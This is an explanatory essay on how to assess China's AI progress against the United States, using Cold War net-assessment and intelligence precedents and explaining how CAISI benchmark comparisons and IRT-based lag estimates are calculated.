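# Net assessment of Chinese AI progress, and whether it requires knowing what US labs hold unreleased

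## What net assessment is and what the claim says

Net assessment compares two rivals by studying them together, including how each reacts to the other and how the balance between them shifts over the years. The US Department of Defense took it up in the early 1970s to compare American and Soviet military power. People now ask a similar question about China and artificial intelligence (AI). They usually want to know how many months Chinese systems take to match the best American ones.

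Any such answer is incomplete, because American AI companies use new systems in-house before releasing them and may never release some of them. The best American system at a given moment may therefore be one that no outsider has tried. This leads to the claim that US intelligence agencies cannot judge the gap with China, or make sense of a new Chinese release, unless they also know what American companies have built and not released. That is an odd requirement for agencies whose job is to study foreign countries. It would have seemed less odd to the people who set up net assessment, because they dealt with a similar division of knowledge inside their own government.

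### Models, benchmarks and weights

The systems in question are mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer trains the model by running large amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting these numbers. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Because that level keeps rising, a frontier model can become an ordinary one within a year.

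An unreleased model is one that has been built but isn't available to the public, though its developer's staff may use it every day. Developers may delay a release to do more safety tests, find a cheaper way to run the model, or wait for a better commercial moment.

To compare models, testers give them the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They can do this only with models they can access. Many Chinese developers publish open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek did this with its V3 and R1 models in December 2024 and January 2025. Most of the strongest American models run only on servers the developer controls, and users send requests to them. An analyst in Washington can therefore examine an open-weight Chinese model directly, but cannot test an unreleased model from either country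 unless someone grants access.

### What makes an assessment "net"

The word "net" comes from business, where a company subtracts costs from revenue to get its net profit. The Yale political scientist Paul Bracken explains in *Net Assessment* (2006) that the method's founders similarly wanted to combine both sides' actions into one overall judgement.

An ordinary intelligence estimate describes only the opponent. An estimate of a Soviet bomber force would give the number of aircraft, their range and their likely purpose. A net assessment of the same force would also have to cover American air defences and war plans, and how the Soviet Union would respond if the United States changed them. For AI, an estimate would cover Chinese laboratories, chips and models. A net assessment would compare these with their American counterparts and examine, for example, how Chinese developers respond when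 the United States tightens its chip export controls.

Bracken calls net assessment a practice, meaning a set of skills that people can improve, as managers do with marketing. Its usual tools are scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgement. Practitioners mostly avoid elaborate computer models, which he thinks hide how uncertain the relations among the variables are. They prefer to use simple numbers and think at length about what those numbers mean. They also study long periods. Bracken notes that China's forces changed little from one year to the next, yet over twenty years the number of missiles facing Taiwan rose from almost none to more than 800.

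Much of the skill in net assessment lies in noticing how rivals differ. In the 1970s General Motors watched Ford and Chrysler, which worked as it did, and missed Toyota and Nissan, which handled inventory and production differently. Bracken adds that analysts misread Soviet weapons programmes when they looked for a carefully optimised plan, because design bureaus with political influence were getting a disproportionate share of the money. Analysts call the underlying mistake mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an opponent thinks, builds or chooses as one's own side does. By these standards, a single figure for the lag in months is rather limited. It measures how soon one side matches the other's best model on tests, but not how widely each country uses its models or whether the Chinese companies are even pursuing the same goals.

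The founding papers are less definite than Bracken's guide. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973), dated 29 March, relayed President Richard Nixon's order for a series of "national net assessments" and asked for a paper that would begin by defining net assessment. On the same day Andrew Marshall (1973), in *Program for National Net Assessment*, advised a White House colleague that officials could discuss the range and types of topics but should not negotiate a definitive list of the first assessments, because that would foreclose Henry Kissinger's options. Marshall, who went on to lead the work for four decades, evidently wanted to leave its scope open. The defence analyst Thomas Skypek, in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, a history based on declassified documents, later described the method as comparative, diagnostic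 and forward-looking.

*National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, written by Nixon's staff and since published by the State Department, was more exact about who should take part. It set up a permanent committee of representatives from State, Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff.

### Red data and blue data

Military planners call information about their own side blue data and information about the opponent red data. The 1973 committee brought together the people who held each kind, and Bracken's account of large organisations explains why this seemed necessary. A large organisation divides its problems among departments. The United States divided national security between the armed forces and the civilian intelligence agencies, and each guarded its own role and worried about releasing information that might help an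 enemy. The agencies collected red data and left blue data to the military, which owned the weapons and wrote the war plans.

Bracken thinks that often nobody higher up put the two halves together, though many people assumed somebody did. In his example from the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation overrated the Soviet bomber force because the few intelligence officials who knew about its engine trouble could not tell them. Those analysts were missing data about the Soviet side (red), whereas the missing data in the claim about AI is about the US side (blue).

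AI also complicates the old arrangement because the most important blue (US) data belongs to private companies. In 1973, an intelligence analyst who needed information about an American bomber could ask the Pentagon and might get it. The Pentagon does not build frontier models, and State, Defense and the CIA would still lack the companies' data even if they pooled everything they had.

Bracken's article also gives a reason not to overestimate the importance of secrets. He compares net assessment to Wall Street, where investors have roughly the same information on prices and company performance, yet some do far better than others. If AI is similar, an analyst may be able to do most of a net assessment through careful work on public evidence. But the RAND case shows the limit of the comparison, because those analysts could not have learned from public evidence that the engines were failing,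 however carefully they studied it.

### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment grew out of a 1973 agreement between Kissinger and the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, according to Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst who once served on its staff. Its job was to give the secretary independent assessments of where the military competition with the Soviet Union stood, which way it was moving, where the United States had an advantage or a weakness, and what problems and opportunities lay ahead. Marshall directed the office until January 2015, and James Baker succeeded him that May.

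The office was always small. It had a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to the copy of Krepinevich's essay posted by the think tank CNAS (2025). Krepinevich credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead, though he wrote the essay to defend the office a few weeks after the Pentagon had moved to close it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave that order on 13 March 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) obtained the memo, in which he reassigned the office's civilian employees within the department, returned its military personnel to their services, and cancelled related contracts. He restored the office in October 2025, with a lower standing and a smaller budget. The office has always studied the military balance, and that mandate does not give anyone the right to look inside a private AI company.

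### What the agencies have published about Chinese AI

The intelligence community consists of the US agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), that collect and analyse intelligence, mainly on foreign matters. Each year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes their joint view of threats to the country in the Annual Threat Assessment. The latest appeared on 18 March 2026. That day Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told a Senate committee that China is the most capable competitor in AI and aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

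The report itself gives more detail on how China competes. In passages quoted in Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies write that China is driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, through a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing foreign partnerships. The 2025 edition already included the 2030 goal. According to Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), the new edition adds a separate section on technology, in which the agencies stress that the United States needs to keep its lead in AI and chip manufacturing.

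Gabbard's remarks contain no figure for the size of that lead, and neither Defense One nor Kozlowskyj reports one from the document. "Most capable competitor" ranks China among America's rivals and would be true whether Chinese models trailed by two months or two years. The 2030 date describes an ambition. Talent, data and funding are all red data, so the agencies' published work on Chinese AI is closer to an ordinary estimate than to a net assessment. Their classified work may go further.

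Outside the intelligence community, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited this figure in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### Three strengths of the claim

An analyst might accept the seven-month figure as a fair comparison of released models but know nothing about unreleased ones. Stronger and weaker versions of the claim differ on how much that analyst knows about the real gap.

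In its strong form, the claim is that nobody can judge the gap at all without knowing about unreleased American models. The true figure could be seven months, or two, or thirty. For this to hold, the release delay (the time between a model reaching a capability inside its developer and the public release of that capability) would have to be so variable and so well hidden that outsiders could not put any limit on it, which is a demanding condition. If outsiders had good grounds for thinking that companies rarely hold back a capability for more than, say, half a year, the public record would narrow the range of possible gaps, and the strong form would be false.

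A more moderate version of the claim is that the analyst can estimate the gap, but the estimate will be biased. If American companies hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, a comparison of released models makes the American lead look smaller than it is. If Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer, the comparison makes the lead look larger. The analyst therefore needs data on both countries to determine the size of the bias, or even its direction. The bias may also be fairly easy to correct, because an analyst who knew the typical delay in each country could adjust for it without learning about any particular unreleased model.

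The weakest version of the claim is only that the estimate becomes less precise. It may still be right on average, but the range might be four to ten months instead of six to eight (the numbers are invented for illustration). This version is hard to deny, since an unknown delay must add some uncertainty. The wider range matters only if someone would decide differently at four months than at ten.

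Interpreting a single release is a separate problem. When a Chinese company publishes a model, analysts want to know how capable it is, what it cost, and whether its makers found something new. They can assess its capability by testing it against released American models. Blue data is most useful for judging novelty. If an American laboratory disclosed that it had privately tried the same technique a year earlier, an apparent breakthrough would look like a rediscovery. An analyst could answer all three questions correctly and still misjudge the gap, because a release does not reveal what its developer is keeping back.

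### Who makes the claim

The strong form is hard to find in print under a named author. The closest seems to be a proposal by Tim Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, a nonprofit research organisation, in testimony to the House science committee on 8 April 2025. Fist called for a dedicated government team that would combine information from the intelligence community and the top American developers. The team would predict the capabilities of unreleased models from weights, research, code or indirect signals, interpret foreign chip specifications, and forecast the implications for national security, especially in cyber and biological weapons. He suggested housing it at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, perhaps within its AI Safety Institute.

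Fist's reasons concerned the government's lack of technical skill and had little to do with American secrets. He pointed out that DeepSeek had published its research and that its reliance on American chips was publicly known. He blamed the lack of skill for Washington's surprise at DeepSeek's impact, and for a first official reaction that relied on the company's own account of its models. The people who build and stress-test the most capable models work almost entirely outside government, and he wanted the team to hire some of them. These recruits would bring a good deal of blue knowledge, although Fist did not make that argument.

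Fist also treats the gap as something that can be estimated. He told the committee that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the state of the art. In a footnote, he explains that V3 roughly equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic, on benchmarks, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reportedly finished training about eight months before V3. Outsiders learn when a model finished training only if its developer reveals it, so the estimate already uses some blue data. Using that data changes the result. Fist places the comparable American models in mid-2024 and V3 in December, and counting between those dates gives a gap closer to six months. If he dated V3 by its release, he was also comparing an internal American date with a public Chinese one, which overstates the American lead. All this fits the moderate version of the claim much better than the strong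 one.

Congress has since asked for a lot of data on adversaries (red) and little on the US side (blue). The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee (LawAI). The committee must analyse what adversaries are doing in AI, including any pursuit of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches human experts across most fields), and report by 31 January 2027 (Harper, 2025). The *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from August, would require cabinet secretaries to report on China's advanced AI within 180 days and then annually for three years.

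A House spending bill from the spring of 2026 comes closer to a net assessment. The South China Morning Post reported that the draft would have the State Department compare Chinese progress with that of American systems over the same period. But the draft specifies independent, publicly available benchmarks, on which few unreleased models appear.

In June, Representative Pat Harrigan (2026) went further in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. He proposed a Pentagon cell that would track Chinese AI and have access to classified reporting from the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. He also proposed an exchange programme that would send Pentagon AI staff to leading AI laboratories for at least 90 days at a time. The stated purpose of the exchange is to keep the staff's technical expertise current, so anything they learned about unreleased models would be a by-product.

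## What Cold War assessments show about knowing one's own side

During the Cold War the US government had the blue data that it now lacks in AI. It ran the bombers and missiles and paid for the laboratories that designed the warheads. If knowing one's own side were enough to judge a rival, American estimates of Soviet forces should have been good. Washington has since declassified many of those estimates, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union really had.

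### The missile gap

From late 1957 to mid-1961, US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) much faster than the United States. Politicians and journalists called the supposed shortfall the missile gap. The agencies gave their views in joint reports called National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA drafted these, and the armed services' intelligence branches could dissent from them.

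The analysts' early guesses were fairly accurate. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history written for the CIA by its former estimator Raymond Garthoff, reports that between 1954 and March 1957 they expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. Then the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Alarmed, the analysts moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and raised their forecasts of how many missiles would follow. The table compares some of the forecasts in Garthoff's history with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

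| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Soviet ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Joint estimate | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | 209 at most |
| December 1960 | Air Force dissent | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 at most |
| June 1961 | Joint estimate | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 at most |
| October 1964 | Joint estimate | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

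Even the more restrained figures were far too high. In a forecast for mid-1961, which historians have published in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies expected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers. Every member of the board that approved the text thought more than 200 unlikely. Even the low end was 35 times the true number.

Garthoff gives two main causes. The analysts had too little information about Soviet missiles, and they filled the gaps with worst-case assumptions, which seemed more prudent than hopeful ones. They did not know how well the tests had gone, how many missiles the factories could make, or how hard Soviet leaders wanted to push the missile program. In a 1960 text published by the State Department, they admitted that an exhaustive re-examination had failed to establish Soviet ICBM production.

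Soviet engineers stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, and US intelligence agencies disagreed about why. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the engineers had run into trouble, while Air Force analysts thought the missile worked and was already being deployed. Nothing anyone knew about American missiles could settle the matter. Satellite photographs settled it in 1961 by revealing that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of their bulky first ICBM, the SS-6, and were waiting for a better one. The agencies cut their ICBM figures that September and concluded, in a revised estimate that the State Department has published, that most of the Soviet capacity to attack the United States lay in bombers and submarine-launched missiles.

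All of these errors were about red data. The armed services helped write the estimates, so some of the people involved knew the American missile programme. The Air Force, which was building the US ICBM force and presumably knew most about what such a programme involves, made the highest forecasts, while the Army and Navy came closest to the truth. This doesn't prove that knowing about American missiles made the Air Force's forecasts worse, because the Air Force also had its own missile programmes to defend, and Garthoff thinks institutional interest swayed the services' analysts more than the CIA's.

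By 1964, as the last row of the table shows, the analysts were forecasting too few Soviet missiles, although they could count existing ones quite accurately from satellite photographs. They reasoned that Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent, which a few hundred well-protected missiles would provide, and they did not believe the Soviet Union would try to match the American total. Garthoff finds this hard to understand. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, and it had chosen a force of more than 1,000 ICBMs. The analysts could have seen from their own country's example that a superpower seeking deterrence may buy far more than the minimum.

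Some years earlier, the agencies had written in an estimate published by the State Department that the growth of US retaliatory forces would substantially affect Soviet planning after 1961. Data on US forces would have improved the later forecast. Everybody had that data, but the analysts didn't give it enough weight.

### When the home side is a bad guide

Using one's own side as a guide can also lead to serious errors, as in mirror-imaging, where analysts assume the adversary does things the way their own side does. They are tempted to do this when they lack data on the adversary, because they already have data on their own side. The mistake is hard to notice because the way their own air force does things can look like the way any sensible air force would.

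The best-documented case in Garthoff's history concerns tanker aircraft. In the 1950s the Soviet Union was building a large force of medium bombers, which lacked the range for a proper intercontinental campaign. The US Air Force had solved this problem by refuelling its own medium bombers in the air. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to do the same, and in 1954 they forecast 850 tankers by 1959, even though the Soviet Air Force had no experience of aerial refuelling. In 1956 they still expected 350 to 400 by 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union never acquired more than about 70.

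The analysts had assumed that Soviet planners shared the American preoccupation with intercontinental attack. But the Soviets were at least as worried about the US and NATO nuclear forces stationed around their borders, which medium bombers could reach without help. The same assumption also led the analysts to underestimate the weapons that Soviet leaders did want. They expected the medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. Early in 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the total eventually reached 709. In 1963 they suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging behind and admitted to "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many weapons aimed at what they called peripheral areas, although Europe was peripheral only from an American point of view.

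So a single false assumption made one forecast much too high and two others much too low. This makes mirror-imaging hard to correct for. An analyst who knows that past estimates were too high can lower the next one, but doing so would have made the bomber and missile forecasts worse.

Some analysts saw the danger at the time. A June 1961 estimate (CIA 1961) warned that the two countries might not use their missiles in the same way, which limited what anyone could infer from American experience. The American example would have misled analysts about tankers but helped them with the ICBM forecasts of the 1960s. Its usefulness seems to depend on whether the two sides had the same problem. Both needed enough ICBMs to survive a surprise attack, but only the United States depended on tankers to get its medium bombers to their main targets. An analyst can't always tell in advance whether the two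 sides share a problem.

Mirror-imaging later became an accusation in a political fight. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts known as Team B, chosen for their darker view of Soviet aims, write a rival assessment from the same secret data. *From the Archives* (2025), in which the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, reprinted part of Team B's report, credits Team B with changing how the CIA judged the Soviet threat, partly by exposing mirror-imaging. Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect and that virtually all its criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who commented on Garthoff's paper, replied that the exercise was still useful because it made analysts consider the possibility that Soviet leaders saw nuclear weapons differently. Both may be right,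 since Team B could correctly warn against assuming the Soviet Union was like the United States and still misjudge it.

### Able Archer and the war scare

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces reacted differently than they had to any earlier round. They put air units in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, and Soviet intelligence officers abroad received urgent orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. In May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies told President Ronald Reagan that Soviet leaders did not perceive any genuine danger of imminent conflict, and that the talk of war was propaganda.

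The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence work for the White House, reopened the question five years later. Its members read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the Board believed that the fear had been real and that the agencies had understated the danger in what they told the president. The public could not read the report until the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that campaigns for declassification, won its release after twelve years of trying.

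American officers knew a great deal about their own side. NATO held the exercise every year and announced it. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who then ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, recalled that the planners had deliberately chosen an uncontroversial scenario. The National Security Archive's *Editorial Note*, by State Department historians, quotes his account at length.

Perroots lacked full information about the Soviet side. On 5 November he read a report that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany had gone on alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment. He told his commander that this was probably a reaction to the exercise, and advised that the evidence did not justify raising the real alert level of American forces. He learned only from a message of 2 December that another Soviet air army had gone on alert and had prepared for immediate use of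 nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

Soviet air units had also stopped flying, and the Americans took about a week to raise even a limited warning. The halt ran into a weekend and then the 7 November holiday for the Russian Revolution, so it always had an innocent explanation.

In the May 1984 estimate, US analysts admitted that they could not yet examine in detail how the Soviet Union might have assessed recent US and NATO exercises and reconnaissance flights. The Board took this to mean that the analysts did not know what Soviet leaders thought or how those leaders made decisions, and had not properly assessed the Soviet reaction to Able Archer. Even with a full list of NATO's actions, the analysts would have needed to know which ones the Soviet Union had seen and how it interpreted them.

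The Board did not put the main blame on missing information about US forces, however. It described its criticism as mostly procedural. The analysts had settled on one strong conclusion and explained away the facts that didn't fit, when they should have set out several possibilities. The Board named three:

1. Soviet leaders had not changed their thinking and were using propaganda to slow the American military build-up.
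2. Factions in the Kremlin were exaggerating the American threat for domestic reasons.
3. Soviet leaders really believed that the United States might be preparing to strike first.

It wanted analysts to weigh each of these explanations by its probability and by the harm that would follow if they wrongly rejected it. An analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought genuine fear was the least likely explanation, but dismissing a real fear of attack could have helped to start a nuclear war, whereas taking propaganda too seriously would have done much less harm. The analysts could have made that comparison with the data they had.

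The Board did criticise how the government handled its own side. The government knew about its own actions, but the agencies' assessments never prompted it to reconsider which of them might look to Moscow like preparations for war. The Board recommended a review of how the United States managed its military exercises and intelligence collection.

Knowing American intentions may even have made Soviet behaviour harder to interpret. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it difficult to believe that Soviet leaders feared an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. Soviet leaders did not have that knowledge. William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, had a better test, which was to look at what the Soviet side was doing. In a June 1984 memo to Reagan, he pointed out that some of the Soviet measures were expensive. The army had stopped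 helping with the harvest, and tractor factories had switched to making tanks. These measures cost more than a government would need to spend just to frighten foreigners.

The case is less settled than the missile gap, which satellites eventually resolved. The Board relied partly on what Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer, revealed after he defected to Britain in 1985. The State Department historians think it is still unclear from the available evidence whether Soviet commanders or political leaders believed an attack was coming.

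### Reading Soviet nuclear tests

Nuclear intelligence is the best precedent for the claim that data about one's own side helps in assessing a rival, because the Americans used what they knew about their own weapons to interpret physical evidence from the other side.

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States was already running a system to detect such tests, largely because intelligence officials had turned to the people who built the American bomb. In September 1946, according to a declassified history posted by the National Security Archive, the head of the Central Intelligence Group (the CIA's predecessor) wrote to General Leslie Groves, whose wartime bomb project had also pioneered ways of detecting foreign nuclear work, including test explosions.

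The bomb produced the system's 112th alert. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111, according to another National Security Archive collection, so one radioactive air sample was hardly proof. Aircraft collected more samples, and specialists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a company called Tracerlab analysed them. A bomb splits heavy atoms, and many of the fragments are radioactive, each kind decaying at its own known rate. All the fragments in bomb debris formed at the same moment, so the proportions that remain point to a single date. A nuclear reactor produces fragments over months, so anything that leaks from it contains fragments of different ages. The scientists knew what to look for because they had studied debris from American explosions. They dated the Soviet explosion to between 26 and 29 August, and President Harry Truman announced it on 23 September.

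The same knowledge had not enabled analysts to predict the date of the Soviet test, which came one to four years sooner than they expected, according to the History News Network. They knew exactly how long the American project had taken, but they had no spies inside the Soviet one, as the historian Michael Gordin explains in the magazine Cabinet (2009). Expertise from the American programme let them recognise the bomb within weeks of the explosion, once they had caught some of its debris in a filter, but it couldn't replace information about how far along the Soviet project was.

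The government later made this use of weapons expertise permanent. In 1965 the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons work, signed a memorandum of understanding. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US warhead design laboratory, set up a Special Projects Group called Z Division to give the intelligence agencies technical assessments of foreign nuclear programmes. According to its website, the laboratory draws on its own nuclear expertise to assess the design, testing and production of foreign weapons and the doctrine for using them.

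The agencies had good reason to want analysts beside designers. If a Soviet test produced an unusual mixture of debris, a designer might know which kinds of warhead could have caused it, or remember an American experiment that failed in a similar way. Much of that knowledge was secret, and some of it was probably never written down. The physics was also the same in both countries, so an American test was a much safer guide to a Soviet test than American air strategy was to Soviet air strategy. A designer could still go wrong by assuming that Soviet engineers would choose the American solution when physics allowed several.

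### The dispute over comparing forces

The CIA had a harder time getting blue data about missiles and bombers into its estimates. By a convention dating from the late 1940s, it described the makeup of Soviet forces, and only the Pentagon judged how they would fare against American ones. Stansfield Turner, President Jimmy Carter's Director of Central Intelligence, broke with this convention in the 1979 annual estimate of Soviet strategic nuclear forces. He added measures of what those forces could accomplish, which depended on American forces too. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the services' intelligence chiefs strongly objected. Garthoff observes that Turner's measures made Soviet capabilities look less impressive.

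Memos collected in the CIA's *Talking Points to Be Used with the Secretary of Defense* (1980) show how much Turner depended on the Pentagon's goodwill. His staff needed American force figures and projections for the comparison, and hoped that Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, would provide them. In March 1980 Turner told Brown that he was removing some of this material from the current estimate. By Turner's account, Brown answered that he didn't mind the CIA doing net assessments but didn't want them in National Intelligence Estimates, which carried too much prestige. At a meeting of the estimate's main readers in May, Defense officials firmly opposed including such comparisons, while staff from the National Security Council and the State Department wanted them. All agreed that the government needed better assessments of the nuclear balance.

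Brown also had a reason beyond protecting his department's territory. In a memo that April, he warned that calculations of a nuclear exchange depended entirely on assumptions about each side's forces and tactics, and that the current calculations left out attacks on command systems and most situations short of a major exchange. He added that the Soviet assessment mattered most, because the main purpose of the American arsenal was to deter. On this view, an American analyst with perfect data on both sides would still have to work out how the balance looked to Soviet leaders, which is much the same problem the Board found in the war scare.

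By the end of 1980 the two camps could not agree on a single text, so the annual estimate came out with two complete sets of key judgements. The military intelligence chiefs wrote in theirs that net assessments from a US perspective "are not a proper function of intelligence". Turner replied that it was not in the national interest for the Pentagon to control all comparisons of its own forces with others. His successor, Casey, also claimed the right to make such comparisons in 1981 and met the same dissent. The two sides settled the dispute by having the CIA work more closely with the Pentagon's net assessment office and keep net assessments out of the national estimates.

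Garthoff's figures suggest what an account of Soviet forces could miss if it left out American ones. Between 1968 and 1972 the Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers, a build-up that Team B and others called unprecedented. In the five years before that, the United States had added 1,060. It then stopped adding missiles because putting several warheads on each one was a better use of its money. The Soviet Union passed the American total of missiles and bombers in 1973 while falling further behind in warheads. In 1980 it had 6,000 warheads to America's 9,200. Someone who saw only the Soviet launcher count would have noticed a steady rise, but would have needed American data to learn that the competition had shifted to warheads.

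Team B wrote in its report, which the CIA has released, that it had not attempted anything like a net assessment and mentioned US capabilities only to put some Soviet programmes in perspective. It still asserted that the Soviet build-up exceeded any requirement for mutual deterrence. Garthoff points out that this raises the question of why the United States had built even larger forces when it said its aim was deterrence.

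The rule against comparisons was also applied unevenly. In 1983 the National Intelligence Council, which oversees the national estimates, wrote in a memorandum that the United States had "faltered in the 1970s" while the Soviet Union modernised. Garthoff regards this as the kind of judgement on American policy that the agencies were supposed to avoid, but the Pentagon did not object. Perhaps objections to a comparison depended as much on which side it made look stronger as on the principle.

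### What carries over to AI

These cases are a better test of whether data on one's own side is sufficient than of whether it is necessary. The estimators of 1960 had that data and still got the Soviet missile force wrong, so a full list of unreleased American models would not, by itself, reveal what a Chinese laboratory has built. But the Cold War offers no good example of the opposite case, where analysts see the rival's systems fairly well and their own country's best systems poorly. Unlike a count of Soviet missiles, a lag in months depends on both sides, so a mistake about the American frontier changes the answer directly.

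The evidence is different too. A nuclear test scatters debris and a satellite can photograph a missile launcher, but a company can train and use a model in private without leaving such distinctive signs. When a Chinese company releases a model with open weights, however, American analysts can examine the model itself, which they could not do with a Soviet bomb. People who have built similar systems can help explain how it works, as American weapons scientists helped interpret the fallout from the Soviet test of 1949. They are also prone to mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side does things as they would, and this risk matters most when analysts estimate computing power.

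The team that Tim Fist proposed to Congress would be a kind of Z Division for AI. Z Division was easier to arrange because the government already funded the weapons laboratories and two federal agencies could settle the terms in a memorandum. Even so, Turner had trouble getting American force data from a fellow member of the Carter administration. An AI company with competitors and investors has stronger reasons to withhold data, and it may have a stake in the result, as the Air Force did in its missile estimates. A company that wants tighter export controls benefits if its Chinese rivals seem close behind, while one raising money may prefer them to seem far behind.

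## How a gap in months is calculated

A difference in benchmark scores does not show whether one model is two months or a year behind another. In December 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests American and Chinese models, published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored 3 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-5 on a set of difficult science questions and 15 points below it on a cyber benchmark. CAISI wrote that Kimi still lagged the leading US models, but did not say by how long.

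The public lag is the number of months between the release of a US model and the release of a Chinese model with about the same measured capability. To calculate it, analysts have to decide which tests to use, how to combine them and what counts as equal, and any of these choices can move the result by months.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published a full calculation for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and concluded that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months. CAISI reported results on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows V4 Pro's scores beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

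| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
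| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The cyber benchmark has 285 difficult hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated V4's score from a sample of them. PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. PortBench and the part of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, meaning their owners keep the questions private so that models cannot train on them, though a few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions.

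Models often do better when they can work on a task for longer, so CAISI limited the number of tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The limit was one million tokens (by a weighted count) on PortBench and the cyber benchmark, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. On these tasks the models also used the same agent, a program that lets a model run commands and see the results. CAISI ran V4 at maximum reasoning effort with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a mistake in its set-up.

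CAISI weighted the domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. This matters a lot for V4, which nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but is far behind it in cyber. GPT-5.5 leads by 20 percentage points in a simple average over the five domains, but by only 14 in a simple average over the nine benchmarks, because the three mathematics competitions then together count three times as much as the one cyber test. Neither choice is wrong, though the three competitions probably measure much the same ability.

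### From scores to a single scale

CAISI used a method inspired by Item Response Theory (IRT) rather than simple averages. Psychologists developed IRT for exams, and it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, on one scale. CAISI treated each model as a test-taker and each task as a question, and fitted the data from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

In the version CAISI chose, each model has one number for its ability, θ, and each task has one number for its difficulty, δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

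p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. If ability is higher by 1, p is 73%, and if it is lower by 1, p is 27%. A computer searches for the θs and δs that best fit the successes and failures in the data, so a task that only strong models solve ends up with a high δ, and a model that solves such tasks ends up with a high θ.

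The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, δ cancels out, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same multiple on every task. CAISI can therefore express the difference between two models as one number.

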